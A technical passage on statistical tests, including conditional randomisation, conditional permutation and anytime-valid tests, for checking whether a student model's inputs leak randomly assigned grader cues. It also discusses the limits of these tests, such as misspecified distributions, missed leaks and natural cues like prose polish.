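The developer can check whether errors become more predictable as difficulty rises within the trusted sample. If they do, errors are probably even more predictable on the harder cases outside it. The developer can also have less skilled graders mark arguments that are hard for them but that experts can check. This shows how people err when arguments are too hard for them, but experts may make different mistakes on arguments that are too hard for everyone.

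## Randomising the cues so that their distribution is known

The audits so far use the grader's cues as they occur, but a developer who controls what the grader sees can assign a cue at random. Suppose the developer attaches a note to every submission claiming that a colleague found the argument valid (a favourable note) or invalid (an unfavourable one), and tosses a coin to choose which. The student sees only the argument, without the note. The cue S is now the note, and the developer knows its distribution because they chose it.

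Randomising the cues avoids the impossibility theorem. The null distributions for which every test fails make S depend on Z in ways too intricate to learn. If a fair coin decides S whatever the value of Z, no such distribution can have produced the data. Sutherland notes that when the distribution of S given Z is known, some tests are valid at every sample size and have power approaching 100% against every fixed alternative. The kernel test with exact embeddings, described earlier, relies on similar knowledge, but the standard method works with any statistic.

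### Redrawing the cues

Candès and colleagues proposed this method, the conditional randomisation test, in *Panning for Gold* (2016). For the grader, it works as follows:

1. Choose a statistic T that is large when the inputs seem to reveal the cues, and compute it on the real data.
2. Draw a new cue for every example from its known distribution given Z, ignoring X. Keep X and Z as they are, and recompute T.
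3. Repeat the second step until there are M sets of redrawn cues.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of redraws with T at least as large as the real one) / (M + 1), and reject independence if p is at most the chosen level.

The probability of a favourable note can vary between submissions as long as the developer records it. Suppose this probability is 60% for long arguments and 30% for short ones, so Z is length. Before looking at the notes, the developer notices that 100 of the 1,000 stripped arguments, 60 long and 40 short, end in a blank line, which the note's template might have left behind. Let T be the number of favourable notes among these 100. Without a leak, T would average 60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.3 = 48, but its actual value is 60. If 8 of 999 redraws of the notes reach 60 or more, about the expected number, p is (1 + 8)/1,000 = 0.009 and the developer rejects independence. At the 5% level,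 the developer would still reject it with up to 49 such redraws.

The probability of a false alarm is at most the level α. To prove this, suppose X and S are independent given Z. Once we fix X and Z, the real cues and every redrawn set follow the same known distribution. The real T and the M redrawn values are therefore M + 1 independent draws from one distribution, and the real T is equally likely to have any rank among them. For p to be at most α, the real T must be among the α(M + 1) largest values, which has a probability of at most α. Ties can only raise p. The proof holds for any sample size, any choice of T and any distribution of X.

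The 1 in the formula counts the real data. Without it, a developer using 19 redraws would report p = 0 whenever the real T was the largest of the 20, which happens 5% of the time under the null hypothesis.

### Which statistic to use

A poor statistic cannot cause too many false alarms, but it can miss a leak. Katsevich and Ramdas (2020), in *On the power of conditional independence testing under model-X*, prove that a statistic based on the likelihood is the most powerful against any single specified alternative. Here, that statistic is calculated by dividing the probability a perfect probe would give each actual note by the probability with which the developer assigned it, then multiplying these ratios over all submissions. Nobody has a perfect probe, but a good one, scored by logarithmic loss, approximates this statistic.

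If the developer trains the probe once on separate data, each redraw only requires new scores. The developer can also train it on the test data, but must then retrain it for every redraw, which means 1,000 training runs when M is 999. *Panning for Gold* names the amount of computation required as a major limitation of the test.

Banerjee's *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* avoids most of this computation by redrawing each cue only once. Under the null hypothesis, the real cue and the redrawn one are interchangeable. The test uses a kernel to measure how far the data with real cues differ from the data with redrawn cues. It then repeatedly swaps each example's two cues with probability 1/2 and checks how often the difference is at least as large as the original one. The similarities between examples need to be calculated only once. The false-alarm guarantee holds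 at every sample size and for any number of coordinates, and the power approaches 100% against every fixed alternative as the sample grows.

If a fair coin decides each note, however, the redrawn note matches the real one half the time, and those submissions contribute nothing to the statistic. High-dimensional data also cause difficulty. In Banerjee's simulations with 50 examples, power fell below the 5% level as coordinates were added to Z, because the distances between examples became too similar. Power recovered when the sample grew with the square of the number of coordinates.

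### Permuting the cues

Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, keep the observed cues and change only which example has which cue. They choose each rearrangement with probability proportional to the product, over all examples, of the probability of the example's new cue given its Z. This accounts for the link between S and Z, which the ordinary permutation test ignores.

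If a long argument has a favourable note and a short one has an unfavourable note, the assignment probabilities above give the present arrangement a weight of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the swapped one a weight of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The method therefore swaps the two notes with probability 0.12/0.54, or 22%. It divides all the examples into random pairs, decides on each swap in this way, and repeats the process with new pairs. The experiments used 50 rounds. Too few rounds leave the rearranged cues similar to the real ones, which reduces power but does not cause false alarms.

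The permutation test requires the developer to know less about the distribution than the randomisation test does. If every submission has the same chance of a favourable note, the developer can run the test as an ordinary shuffle without knowing that chance. The test also remains valid if some data go missing for reasons that depend only on the note. Suppose the grader fails to return a third of the submissions with unfavourable notes, whatever the argument. This raises the odds of a favourable note by half for every remaining submission, which does not affect the swap probabilities, but the randomisation test would redraw too few favourable notes.

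### When the known distribution is slightly wrong

Let Q be the distribution that the developer uses for the whole list of n cues given Z, and Q* the true one. Berrett and colleagues prove that for both tests

false-alarm rate ≤ α + total variation distance between Q* and Q.

If the real cues came from Q, the test would be exactly valid. Replacing Q with Q* changes the probability of any event, including rejection, by at most the distance between them.

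This distance grows with the sample. Suppose the developer believes the coin is fair, but it gives favourable notes 51% of the time. For 1,000 submissions the distance is about 0.25, so the bound allows a false-alarm rate of up to 30% at the 5% level. A randomisation test that only counts favourable notes would give false alarms about 16% of the time with 1,000 submissions and 64% with 10,000. A sensible statistic compares the notes on different kinds of input and is much less sensitive to this error.

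When nobody has assigned the cues at random, researchers have to estimate their distribution. According to *Reconciling model-X and doubly robust approaches to conditional independence testing* (2022), they usually fit it to the test data and then treat it as known. Fitting it to a large separate sample is safer. Berrett and colleagues estimate that for n test examples and a model with k parameters, the separate sample has to be much larger than n × k. With 1,000 test examples and 20 parameters, n × k is 20,000. Geneticists often have such samples because genomes are plentiful and only records of the disease are scarce. Such a sample is harder to get for a developer who holds the true label fixed, because estimating how S depends on Y requires trusted labels, which are scarce.

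The separate sample must also come from a similar population. Zhang, Chen and Leng (2026), in *CRT*, simulated a case where it did not. At a nominal level of 5%, two versions of the randomisation test gave false alarms 12.4% and 6.7% of the time, and two versions of the permutation test 22.9% and 7.4%. In earlier simulations by Berrett and colleagues, the permutation test was often more robust than the randomisation test, though slightly less powerful, but the new results show that it is not always more robust. In both cases the developer again faces the problem of the regression tests, where errors in a fitted model can look like a leak.

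### Redrawing only what chance decided

Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, reserve the term "randomisation test" for tests that rely on an actual act of randomisation. They call tests that instead assume the examples are interchangeable "quasi-randomisation tests", even if the calculation is identical.

Their example is a trial in which six wards of an Australian hospital lost their weekend health services one after another, in random order. They tested whether patients then stayed longer, without adjusting for differences between wards. Reshuffling the order of the wards, which is what the trial had randomised, gave a p-value of 0.083. Reshuffling which ward each patient had visited gave a p-value close to zero, but the wards had different specialties, so patients were not interchangeable between them. The second method was also unstable. Its confidence intervals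 for the effect with and without adjustment for wards did not overlap.

The developer's redraws must therefore assign notes the same way the original assignment did. If one coin toss decides the note for a whole batch of 50 submissions, then 1,000 submissions use only 20 tosses, and each redraw must give every submission in a batch the same note. Tossing once per batch is also bad for training. If the submissions arrive sorted by topic, all the arguments on one topic may get the same note by chance, and the student can learn the resulting errors. A separate toss for each submission makes this very unlikely for any common topic.

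Redraws also have to follow any restrictions on the original assignment. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2022) applies the randomisation test to surveys in which people choose between invented profiles with random attributes. In one survey, an immigrant fleeing persecution could come only from Iraq, Sudan or Somalia, so the country in such a profile has to be redrawn from those three.

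Their method can also test whether the grader's marks depend on the notes at all, given the arguments. The developer should test this first, because hiding the notes from the student achieves nothing if they do not influence the grader. Comparing average marks could miss an influence if the notes persuade some graders and irritate others. The method uses machine learning to look for any influence, including one that cancels on average. In a survey about candidates for the US Congress, the original study had found no significant average effect of gender, but Ham and colleagues found that gender did matter to voters.

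### Testing after every submission

The sequential kernel test described earlier controls false alarms only approximately because it has to estimate the distributions. With a known distribution the guarantee is exact. Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy (2022), in *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X*, choose a non-negative function h before each new example and multiply the auditor's wealth by

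E = h(S, X, Z) / (average of h(s, X, Z) over cues s from the known distribution).

Under the null hypothesis, the numerator's mean given X and Z equals the denominator, so E has mean 1. As before, the auditor can therefore reject independence at the 5% level once wealth reaches 20.

A natural choice for h is the probability that a probe assigns to the actual note. For a fair coin the denominator is one half, so E is twice that probability. A probe that assigns 60% to one note multiplies wealth by 1.2 when it is right and by 0.8 when it is wrong. If it is right 60% of the time, log wealth grows by an average of 0.020 per submission, so wealth takes about 150 submissions to reach 20. The auditor can retrain the probe on all earlier submissions before each bet.

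Grünwald and colleagues prove that the fastest possible average growth equals the conditional mutual information between X and S given Z. Detecting a leak of 0.0002 nats would thus take about 15,000 submissions, even with a perfect probe. If the distribution is slightly wrong, the excess false-alarm rate has the same bound as before, even when the auditor can stop at any point up to a fixed maximum sample size. In simulations with at most 2,000 examples and a 5% level, their test gave false alarms 4.4% of the time, compared with 6% and 7% for two standard sequential tests.

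*Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing* (2023) uses neural networks for the bets and needed far fewer examples than an earlier sequential test to detect the same dependence. Grünwald and colleagues left open how to build such tests when the distribution is unknown. *Distribution-uniform anytime-valid sequential inference and the Robbins-Siegmund distributions* (2023) provides one modelled on the test of Shah and Peters, but it again requires sufficiently accurate regressions.

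### How the note could still reach the student

If a fair coin decides each note and the note has no way of affecting the student's input, S is independent of X and Y together. It is then also independent of X given Y. The developer gets this from the procedure, without a smoothness assumption, an embedding or a single trusted label. But the note could reach the input in several ways:

- **Shared files.** The developer extracts the bare argument from the grader's copy, and part of the note or its formatting survives.
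- **Metadata.** File sizes, time stamps or the order of the files differ between favourable and unfavourable notes.
- **Later edits.** Someone who has seen the note, or the grader's comments on it, corrects the argument before the student gets it.
- **Selection.** The developer keeps only submissions that passed. If the grader passes a hard argument only when the note is favourable but passes easy ones anyway, difficulty predicts the note among those that remain.
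- **Predictable assignment.** Every second submission gets a favourable note, and the input includes the submission's number.
- **Memory.** The student saw the notes during earlier training and recalls them.

The simplest protection against the first three is to save the student's inputs before tossing the coins and never change them afterwards, so that the results of the tosses cannot affect the inputs.

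A test then checks whether the procedure worked. It resembles *The Classification Permutation Test* (2016), which trains a classifier on characteristics recorded before a treatment to predict who received it, and uses permutations to judge whether the predictions are better than chance. A rejection here is much easier to interpret than one from a kernel or regression test, because a bad regression cannot cause it. Apart from the permitted 5% of false alarms, a rejection means that the assignment differed from the developer's records or that the note reached the input.

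Because the procedure should make the notes independent of the inputs even without holding Y fixed, the developer can run this check on every input, not just the few with trusted labels. But the developer also needs trusted labels to check for one kind of leak. Suppose an editor flags arguments whose notes are wrong. If half the arguments are valid, the flag alone gives no information about whether the note was favourable, but the flag and the true label together reveal it. Without the label, a probe would have to judge validity itself to find this leak.

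### Misses, and cues that nobody assigned

Controlling the false alarm rate does not limit how often a test misses a real leak. Suppose the metadata reveal the note for 20 of 1,000 submissions. A probe that recognises these 20 and guesses the rest at random gets about 510 right, compared with 500 by chance, and a test that counts its correct answers detects the leak only about 15% of the time. A probe that makes predictions only for those 20 would almost always expose the leak, but the developer has to find such a probe. The case for independence therefore depends mainly on the procedure, and is only as strong as the developer's search for ways the note could reach the input.

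The grader's errors can also depend on the input even when the notes do not. The grader may follow the note on hard arguments and ignore it on easy ones, and because the input shows how hard an argument is, it then helps to predict where the grader errs. A fair coin limits the harm, because a note that is right half the time cannot by itself push the error rate above one half. If the grader sometimes judges independently on every kind of argument, and is right more often than not when doing so, the correct mark remains the more common one. This protection disappears if 60% of the notes are favourable. A grader who always follows the note on some kind of invalid argument then passes 60% of these arguments, and the student learns to call them valid.

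The larger limitation is that the grader still reads the prose, so random notes do not remove the influence of polish. A student that cannot see the notes may still copy the errors that polish causes. Planted cues may also work differently from natural ones. A grader might consciously discount a colleague's opinion but not notice the effect of fluent sentences. An experiment with notes can show whether a student copies errors caused by a cue it can see and averages them out when the cue is hidden from it, but the result may not carry over to prose.

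Planted notes also make the labels less accurate. If they raise the error rate in both classes from zero to 20%, the difference between the classes in the chance of a "valid" mark shrinks by 40%, and estimating it with the same relative precision takes roughly three times as many labels or more. A developer who only wants to find leaks in the processing of submissions can plant notes in a small sample and leave that sample's labels out of the training data.

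Randomising the natural cue itself would be better. A language model could rewrite each bare argument in confident or hesitant prose, as in the study of conference papers, with the style chosen by a coin flip. The grader would see only the rewritten version. The requested style would then be independent of the student's input, but the resulting prose would still depend partly on the argument. A tangled argument, for example, may come out clumsy under either instruction. Any part of the style that follows from the content is still a natural cue whose distribution the developer does not know.
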